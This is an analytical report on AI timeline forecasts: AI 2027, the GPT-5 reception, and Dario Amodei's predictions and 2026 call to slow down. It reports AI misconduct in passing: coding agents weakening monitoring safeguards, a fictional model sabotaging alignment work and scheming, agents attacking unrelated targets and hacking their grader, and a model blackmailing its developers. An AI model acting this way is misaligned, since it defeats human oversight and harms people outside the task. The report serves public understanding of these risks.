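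The July restrictions sharply reduced the computing power going into that form of training while teams adapted. A later restriction on a single class of models barely changed the total. On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and confined work on it to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. Restricting one model therefore slows a company less than the drop in that model's computing power would suggest.

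On 20 October OpenAI reported another incident, in which two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. The plan to automate alignment research would rely on such agents to improve monitoring, so the company would also have to prevent them from weakening it.

### Whether the dates serve fundraising

OpenAI announced the 2025 goals on the day it completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation, which freed it from limits in its nonprofit charter and made it easier to raise money. Both *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* and Shah (2025), in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*, mention the dates and the new structure together. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* had already linked AI timelines in general to funding cycles.

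The timing alone is weak evidence of a motive, since a company may put all its news into one broadcast. Altman's explanation of OpenAI's spending is more informative. He put its commitments to computing power at about $1.4 trillion over the years, and wrote that the company was comfortable with this because of the growth it expected in capability and revenue. He thus openly used expected capability to justify a very large sum for data centres, while the safety strategy in the same summary had no budget. This shows that his forecasts supported spending on capability more directly than spending on safety, though not that he chose the dates to impress investors.

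A goal less than a year away is also a risky sales pitch, because investors will notice if the company misses it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki published a warning about the dangers of faster progress on the same weekend that OpenAI announced its AI intern. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Such a warning seems unlikely to help OpenAI raise money, though the company kept its goal of March 2028.

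## AI 2027 and the disappointment over GPT-5

In April 2025, a small group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might go from unreliable assistant to superintelligence by December 2027. In the scenario, a company automates AI research and loses control of what it builds. Six months after the scenario was published, OpenAI announced its goal of building an automated researcher by March 2028, which is later than the fictional company does so.

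The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a shorter scenario that ran to 2026. In it he foresaw limits on chip exports, $100 million training runs and models that reason in writing before they answer. He founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranked first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard, Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people.

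### The plot and its dates

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that starts out three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies sell AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents often bungle tasks. Coding agents begin to change programmers' work |
| Early 2026 | AI assistance makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50 percent faster |
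| Mid-2026 | China's government starts to merge the country's AI research into one project |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs and creates others |
| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model |
| March 2027 | An AI does the work of the best human programmers, faster and more cheaply |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI |
| August 2027 | An AI does the same for every intellectual task in AI research |
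| December 2027 | Superintelligence |

Events speed up in 2027 because AI takes over the work of improving AI, as Good had imagined. By June, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of progress on algorithms every month. But AI 2027 attributes only about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. Computing power keeps growing at its usual rate in the story, so overall progress is only about five times faster than normal.

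In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team follows Sutskever and Leike's 2023 plan of using each model to help align the next. The plan fails because the training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and the team can check a model's honesty only in narrow areas such as well-defined experiments. A model called Agent-4 comes to treat honesty as a constraint to work around, and it sets out to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company.

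The team's evidence is circumstantial. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the undisturbed model had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. An employee leaks a memo about this in October 2027, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to return to a weaker model while a Chinese rival is two months behind. AI 2027 has one ending in which OpenBrain races on and another in which it slows down. Rodriguez and Cox, in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarise the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

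This account of how training goes wrong does not depend on the year being 2027. The date matters mainly because it determines how much alignment research people will have finished and how close the rival will be.

### The most likely year and the median

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when he started the first draft in January 2024. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland confirmed that the scenario's schedule was similar to Kokotajlo's median at that time. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They still considered 2027 the single most likely year and noted in a footnote that their medians were somewhat later.

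A log-normal forecast like Legg's of 2011 peaks at $e^{-\sigma^2}$ times the waiting time to the median, where $\sigma$ measures the forecast's spread. If Kokotajlo's forecast in April 2025 had this shape, with a peak in mid-2027 and a median in mid-2028, he would have given AGI about a 24 percent chance of arriving during 2027 and a 39 percent chance of arriving by the end of that year. The lead author of AI 2027 would therefore have thought that AGI would probably not arrive in the year in the title.

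AI 2027 gave a quantitative argument for taking 2027 seriously. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a person would need for the software tasks that a model can complete. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. If the doublings kept getting faster, by March 2027 AI could succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person years. Two versions of the paper's forecasting model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman programmer. Lifland put his own median at 2030 because he thought the forecasting model might be missing something.

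A pseudonymous critic, titotal, later pointed out that a graph the authors had used to promote the forecast did not show a typical run of their model. The authors agreed, apologised and eventually replaced the curve on their website.

### Readers in Washington

Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance. In *AI #117*, a May 2025 newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz also noted that Vance had talked about reading it, and called his thoughts on AI remarkably good. Vance mentioned the possibility of a pause in AI development but worried that it would hurt the United States in its race with China. One reader on the forum LessWrong thought the scenario had completely failed to persuade Vance. Another thought it an immense success that a vice president had mentioned a pause at all, given that Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with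 China for over a decade.

Congress was also paying more attention. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a country's loss of control over its AI could create an independent superintelligence. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described the hearing at length without mentioning *AI 2027*. It named other possible influences, including an experiment in which an Anthropic model had blackmailed its developers. Only the timing links the hearing to the scenario, which had been published two months earlier. In the same weeks, Congress seemed ready to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, which someone alarmed by the scenario is unlikely to have wanted.

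Vance read AI 2027, so the scenario got attention at the top of the American government. No one has credited it with a law, budget or appointment.

### A disappointing launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after people had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4. The feature that chose which version of the model answered each question was broken. Users also disliked the model's tight usage limits and new personality. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things."

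Much of the disappointment came from the name. People expected a new number to mean a much bigger model, as it had before, but GPT-5 was a refinement of about the same scale. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that OpenAI should have saved the name for a larger model, and pointed out that GPT-5 fell exactly on METR's rising trend. That week, METR urged some caution about such measurements, reporting that AI agents often wrote code that passed automatic tests but needed more work before it could be used.

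Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints his post in full. Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong."

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field's methods, argued in the New York Times that the fever dream of imminent superintelligence was breaking and that governments should rethink policies based on it. He himself then expected AGI in roughly 8 to 15 years, which would have counted as alarmingly soon in any earlier decade.

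### The officials' claims and the scenario's dates

Sacks described something close to the plot of *AI 2027*, though he did not name it. He said that doomers had predicted a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he wrote, the top models were performing about equally well and kept overtaking one another, which shouldn't be possible if one had achieved a rapid takeoff.

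That last inference is sound, but nobody at the AI Futures Project had expected a takeoff by August 2025. In the scenario, AI was only starting to help with research at that point, and the superhuman programmer was 19 months away. Even in early 2026, several competitors in the story match the model OpenBrain had released a few months before. A reader of *AI 2027* should therefore have expected something like a group of closely matched models.

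Sacks had a point about how close the race was. AI 2027 gave the top company a lead of three to nine months, and its authors later judged the actual gap between the best American companies to be zero to two months. But closer competition doesn't make the warning less worrying. In the story, executives hesitate to shut down a dangerous model because a rival is two months behind, and a company with four rivals close behind would have even less time to stop and investigate.

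He was also reassured that AI could not set its own goals, needed careful instructions and produced work that people had to check. AI 2027 had described the agents of mid-2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. He called predictions of mass job losses overhyped, but in the scenario AI does not begin to take jobs until late 2026. On both points, his description matched the early part of the scenario he was apparently rejecting.

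Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes Sacks's caveat that the AI race was "highly dynamic so this could change." Near the end of his post, he repeated that there was no guarantee the situation would continue. His first sentence was much more confident than the evidence he went on to give could justify.

Whether GPT-5 supported Krishnan's claim depends on what he meant by "imminent". It was reasonable evidence against AGI within six months or a year, since it suggested what OpenAI was able to release, but weak evidence about the next two or three years. AI 2027 has OpenBrain announce AGI in July 2027, 23 months after GPT-5, and its authors' median forecasts were later still. Krishnan's other charge, that the idea had been harmful, concerns policy. To support it, he would have had to show that belief in imminent AGI had led to bad decisions, and no test of a model could show that.

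By August 2025, there was better evidence than the disappointment over GPT-5 that AI 2027's timeline was too fast. AI 2027 had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of the year. It reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Its authors had also found problems with their forecasting model, and in July they moved its median date for a superhuman programmer a year and a half later. These were good reasons to expect a slower takeoff, but they didn't show that a takeoff wouldn't happen.

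### No traceable change in policy

Transformer warned that policymakers might now see less need to prepare for transformative AI, and that the worst result of the launch might be a false sense of security in people like Sacks. There is little evidence that policymakers did anything differently as a result. The administration's AI Action Plan came out on 23 July, two weeks before GPT-5, so the disappointment cannot have shaped it.

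The following week's policy news was mixed. President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds, which would make more sense to someone who thought AGI was distant. But White House technology policy staff had reportedly not vetted the proposal. The National Science Foundation announced $75 million for open AI models for American scientists. In Britain, Jade Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser while remaining chief technology officer of the government's AI Security Institute, which does not suggest that the government had lost interest in safety. Transformer listed all of this in the same issue as its warning but did not connect any of it to GPT-5.

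Two officials changed how they talked about AGI, but there is no evidence that the disappointment over GPT-5 affected a law, a budget or an appointment. It may have had some such effect, since a proposal that officials quietly dropped would leave little public trace.

### Later dates in the headlines

The authors went on moving their dates later through 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, they gave these medians for AGI, meaning AI on a par with top experts:

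| When they held the view | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Over a longer period, both men had moved their forecasts much further in the opposite direction, toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

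News outlets reported the latest revision as a delay to a predicted doomsday. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the business magazine Inc said that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. The authors complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that they were once confident about 2027. Several outlets had also compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since publication, but this comparison made the delay look a year longer. Some reports also attributed dates to Kokotajlo that came from Lifland's settings, because the group's website displayed those by default.

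The authors accepted part of the blame, admitting that they had not reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They also changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's. In November 2025, seven months after publication, they had already added a note to the scenario's introduction saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive, which the title did not convey.

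### Seventy to ninety percent of the predicted speed

While the authors were moving their forecasts later, they also compared the scenario with actual events. For each quantity they had predicted, they estimated how fast it was changing as a percentage of the predicted speed. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress in 2025 at about 65 percent. A simple average of the 15 predictions would have given 75 percent, but seven of them concerned computing power, and the authors did not want that subject to dominate the result.

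OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion AI 2027 had predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Progress on METR's measure was 4 percent faster than in a typical run of the authors' model, but a third slower than in their original, faulty graph. The authors judged most of their descriptions of 2025 accurate, though some were easy to get right. For example, AI 2027 had predicted that companies would write documents setting out how their models should behave, which companies were already doing.

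The comparison became more favourable during 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague concluded that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed, depending on what they counted and how they combined it. They thought the chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was very accurate. They considered the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", less accurate, because they saw no sign that Beijing had merged the country's AI projects. Their largest error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI, as measured by a survey they now thought they should not have relied on. Security at the leading companies was also worse than they had imagined.

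Revenue grew much faster than in the story. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) notes that AI 2027 had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) says Anthropic reportedly reached that rate by the end of July, but cautions that AI companies may not all measure revenue in the same way. OpenAI's figure of $40 billion was also above the forecast, so the conclusion does not depend on Anthropic's accounting. High revenue shows that customers find the models useful, but it is weaker evidence of whether the models can take over AI research, which the rest of the plot depends on.

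AI 2027 put superintelligence 32 months after its publication in April 2025. If progress runs at a constant fraction $p$ of the scenario's pace, an event due $t$ months after publication arrives after $t/p$ months, so superintelligence would arrive in about March 2028 at 90 percent of that pace and in early 2029 at 70 percent. These dates assume that the acceleration in the second half of the scenario happens and takes proportionally longer. The data from 2025 and 2026 cannot confirm either assumption. In their first assessment, the authors moved their own projection later to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

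Kokotajlo also estimated the next milestone in another way. He defined an automated coder as an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give it up. If AI makes those programmers $u$ times as productive now, the milestone corresponds to $U$ times, and the quantity $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}.$$

He guessed that $u$ was 2, $U$ was 20 and $d$ was 5 months, which gives a wait of about 21 months, until roughly the spring of 2028. The answer is very sensitive to $u$. Staff at Anthropic put their own speed-up at about 4 times, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found a speed-up of as little as 1.04 times, which would lengthen it to 44 months. METR thought its figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

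Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three methods had given him nearly the same date. That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, since he chose the inputs for each method, and the authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. They also said they had assumed that development would go as fast as is technically possible. If governments slow AI down, a late arrival will not show that the forecasts were wrong.

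### A year in the title

Yudkowsky had disliked the title from the start but kept quiet. In an online argument over Cotra's forecasts, he wrote that the authors were "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet." He thought they had gained short-term attention at the expense of more careful people who were also trying to warn the public.

Kokotajlo replied that his team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Yudkowsky conceded that his silence might have been a mistake. The team had chosen the name by surveying its own members. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his successful 2021 scenario. He now thought that only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better, though the web address proposed for that version, superintelligence2027.com,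 also included the year.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended using the year. He argued that people who believe AI will come so soon should say so loudly, so that others can treat the problem as urgent and everyone can see if they are wrong. This defence works only if the authors believed their forecast. Kokotajlo had already told a sceptical commenter elsewhere that he thought the timeline was that short and had not picked a date to frighten people.

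The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought the timelines in "AI 2027" were too aggressive but was not worried about the title. He argued that if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that no one still regards it as a normal technology, nobody will criticize the choice of year. If it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have prevented criticism.

Barak may be too optimistic about how patiently people judge forecasts. More than two years before the end of 2027, during a period of rapid progress, Sacks and Krishnan announced that the worriers had been wrong. But they were attacking a whole school of thought, and might have done the same if no scenario had a year in its name. The headlines of January 2026 are better evidence for Yudkowsky, because they presented 2027 as a failed prediction that the authors were retreating from. In the title's favor, one participant in the discussion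 doubted that any other would have attracted as much attention, and a less widely read scenario might never have reached Vance.

The authors have since published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement, monitor each other's compliance, and spend a decade on alignment before allowing superintelligence. This time the year is part of a recommendation, and the authors expect superintelligence well before 2040 unless governments act to delay it.

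## Dario Amodei's forecasts and the call to slow down in 2026

While *AI 2027* moved its dates later during 2025, Dario Amodei largely kept to his. In 2016 he had been one of the three friends whose opinions Karnofsky turned into Open Philanthropy's 10 percent forecast. By 2025 he ran Anthropic, which built some of the most capable AI models, so he knew more than outsiders about how fast they were improving. He also had to raise money for the company, and investors pay more for a technology that seems about to change everything.

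Amodei's best-known forecast is of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Each AI in it would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could work alone on a task for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought this could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer. After an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he wrote that it would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030".

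| Date of forecast | What Amodei expected | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | Not yet due |
| March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code | June to September 2025 | Missed, except perhaps at a few companies |
| March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | Possibly by March 2026 | Missed |
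| May 2025 | AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | Misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Not yet due |

### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made his most testable forecast in March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, but he expected AI to take over those tasks eventually.

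Amodei did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, but few people in a foreign policy audience would have understood it so narrowly. As a forecast for the whole software industry, it was wrong. In June 2026, nine months after his deadline, he made a weaker claim about a much smaller group, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". His error was still much smaller than that of Simon, whose predicted computer chess champion arrived thirty years late.

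The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. Suppose a programmer who writes 100 lines a day starts approving another 900 lines a day from an AI. The AI now writes 90 percent of the code, but the programmer writes as much as before and has more to check.

Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses" is harder to judge. In September 2026 Anthropic said that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). AI companies have also made discoveries in cryptography that the White House said posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Amodei had achievements like these in mind. But he predicted systems that would work alone for weeks, and in October OpenAI's agents finished only about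 a third of their four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help.

Amodei said such a system would "possibly" arrive by 2027, so he will be clearly wrong only if 2030 passes without one. But he had also said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost everyone would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and if it hasn't come by the end of 2027, that will count against him.

### Entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Unemployment had not reached that range by May 2026, but the forecast period runs to May 2030.

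In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei explained why his forecast for jobs covered a longer range of dates than his forecast for the technology. He expected AI to become capable of most jobs in much less than five years, but thought companies would be slow to adopt it. Simon had also distinguished between what machines could do and who would do the work. Simon expected the economy to adjust, whereas Amodei expects AI to replace workers faster than they can find other work.

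In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline is consistent with the direction of Amodei's forecast but far smaller than a loss of half of all entry-level jobs, and weak hiring for other reasons may explain some of it.

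The forecast visibly influenced public debate. Barack Obama shared the Axios article within days. In June 2025 Anthropic started a grant programme for research on AI's economic effects. In November Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require companies to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs caused by AI. Hawley justified the bill by saying that, according to experts, AI could drive unemployment "up to 10-20% in the next five years".

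Hawley did not name Amodei, but he gave the same range and outer date. This is better evidence of influence than anything connecting Simon's forecasts to the automation commission of the 1960s, because a legislator cited the number as a reason for a bill. A reporting requirement is a sensible response to such an uncertain forecast, since the data would be useful even if the job losses never happened.

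By September 2026, 80 percent of Americans in a poll cited by Hashim and colleagues thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause mass unemployment. Nobody has measured how much of that concern came from Amodei. Layoffs, other executives' remarks and people's own use of AI may have mattered more.

### A safety threshold based on expectations

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI development. The company meets the threshold if it either observes or forecasts a sufficient speed-up.

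On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The company's stated reason for a safety decision was therefore a forecast, and no document like this filing exists for most of the earlier cases.

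There is a good argument for acting on an expectation that AI development will speed up. Safety measures take time to prepare, and faster development leaves less of it. If the pace doubles, a security system that takes a year to build will be ready only after AI has made what used to be two years of progress. A company that waits until it has measured the acceleration may start too late.

METR published an estimate of that acceleration five days before the filing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

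METR had already found a speed-up, while Anthropic said it was acting on what it expected. Both statements can be true. Well-specified tasks are the easiest to automate, so progress on them may exaggerate how much faster the whole company is moving. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

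*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus had already warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Companies have legal reasons to disclose risks before selling shares, so the warning is more than advertising. But a claim that AI will soon speed up its own development may also attract investors.

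### A resignation and an essay

The danger had become national news two months before the filing. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, since July 2023, first at OpenAI and then, from July 2026, at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that improves itself, and said the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026).

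Coxon was describing what his colleagues thought might happen. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported this in a headline as a whistleblower's statement that AI could kill everyone by 2030. The headline kept the uncertainty but omitted that the belief was his colleagues'.

Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His timeframe runs to 2036, while Coxon's ends in 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean about a 4 percent chance by the end of 2030. But Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and worried mostly about systems that don't exist yet, so his estimate for 2030 would presumably be lower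 still.

Amodei (2026) called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some of the agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and they had tried to hack into the system that graded them.

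The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

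The incident is evidence that present training methods can produce agents that pursue a goal in ways their developers did not intend, and it would still be evidence of this if AI stopped improving. In this argument, the forecast is the reason for companies to slow down now instead of fixing the problem at their usual pace. A reader who doubts the 6-to-12-month forecast can still want better training and monitoring but has less reason to want a slowdown.

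Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every leading AI company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law made such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify that everyone complied.

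He also wrote that he had rejected earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Studying them, he wrote, would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Models can now deceive, cheat and hack, which gives researchers something to study. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

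The closer a capability is, the more developers would have to slow down to gain the same amount of time. If it is $T$ months away at the current pace and they cut that pace to a fraction $p$, they gain $T(1/p-1)$ months. To gain a year, they would have to halve the pace for a capability 12 months away, or cut it to a third for one 6 months away. By METR's later estimate, half of Anthropic's October pace would be roughly the speed of 2024 and most of 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. This supports Amodei's remark that progress would still seem fast, though halving the pace would be a lot to ask of companies competing for customers.

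Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Sam Altman also agreed and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He later clarified that pacing did not mean stopping, only that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", which could mean almost any reduction. Neither man had said how much slower progress should be when *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) presented their replies as part of a growing call for a global slowdown.

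Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who works on making models more capable, thought the proposal was too weak. He argued that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so developers are losing the ability to find out how models behave when they think no one is watching. This is a serious objection to Amodei's plan, because the extra year or two is valuable only if researchers can use it to learn what the models will really do.

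### Hoaxes, motives and missed dates

President Trump responded on Monday 14 September in a series of posts, saying that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that only China was happy about it. He wrote that the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *"I am the Hoax Buster"* (Basu, 2026) recounts that Trump then phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Over speakerphone, Trump told the audience that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax. He also argued that slowing down would waste America's lead over China. According to Martindale, the Chinese authorities had dismissed the safety fears as well.

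In August 2025, David Sacks had used the disappointment over GPT-5 to argue that the doomers were wrong. Now he questioned their motives. He told Amodei and Altman that if their unreleased models scared them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If they did not, he said, people would know that the appeal was a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors, or "an election-season psyop". Vice President Vance similarly said that a company that thinks it is building Frankenstein should stop before it asks for regulation.

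In these statements, Trump, Sacks and Vance mainly accused the executives of acting in bad faith. None of them cited a forecast that had missed its date, although Amodei's forecast about code was an easy example. Huang did cite one. According to Martindale, he called the worries "made up", and later that month he used Hinton's forecast about radiologists against people who predict disaster.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gave a more careful version of the argument from motive, one that supports regulation, unlike Sacks's. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that governments can change its course, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, was preparing to sell shares, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf concluded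 that people should take Amodei's concerns seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

Some features of Amodei's plan would suit a market leader. He wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and an agreement that slowed everyone equally would tend to preserve the companies' existing ranking. In September he unilaterally committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators, which is a smaller sacrifice than slowing down would be.

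The accusation also has problems. Trump asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that the rules would enrich them. The election theory is doubtful too, at least for OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

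Sacks's challenge to slow down alone is stronger than his theory of motives. Each company controls its own research, and Amodei admitted that one of his steps needed nobody's permission. But a company that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead, and competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. Both problems are reasons to involve the government. An executive who benefits from a rule may be right that it is needed, so evidence about motives cannot show whether the agents are dangerous.

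Amodei had anticipated some of this in January, when he complained that sensational voices had dominated the discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without evidence. He thought a backlash had been inevitable. His own essay that month warned of dangers from rogue AI to mass unemployment. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised it as a warning of civilization-level damage, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies were more worth reading than the warnings.

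### Whom the voters believed

The accusations do not seem to have convinced most Americans. In one poll reported by Hashim and colleagues, 60 percent of voters, and 65 percent of swing voters, thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Sixty percent also wanted the United States to slow AI development to make it safe, even if China got ahead. In another poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Among both Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters, 17 percent considered this almost certain.

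In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 17 to 20 September, reported by The Straits Times, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow development. People can consistently believe that AI executives are honest about the danger and that their companies are careless in handling it, which was roughly Coxon's position.

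The pollsters did not ask about dates. A voter who thought the executives were telling the truth about "real dangers" might have been thinking of hacking or job losses and never have heard of the 6-to-12-month timeline. The polls therefore show that most people found the warnings credible in September 2026, but not whether earlier forecasts had made them more or less credible.

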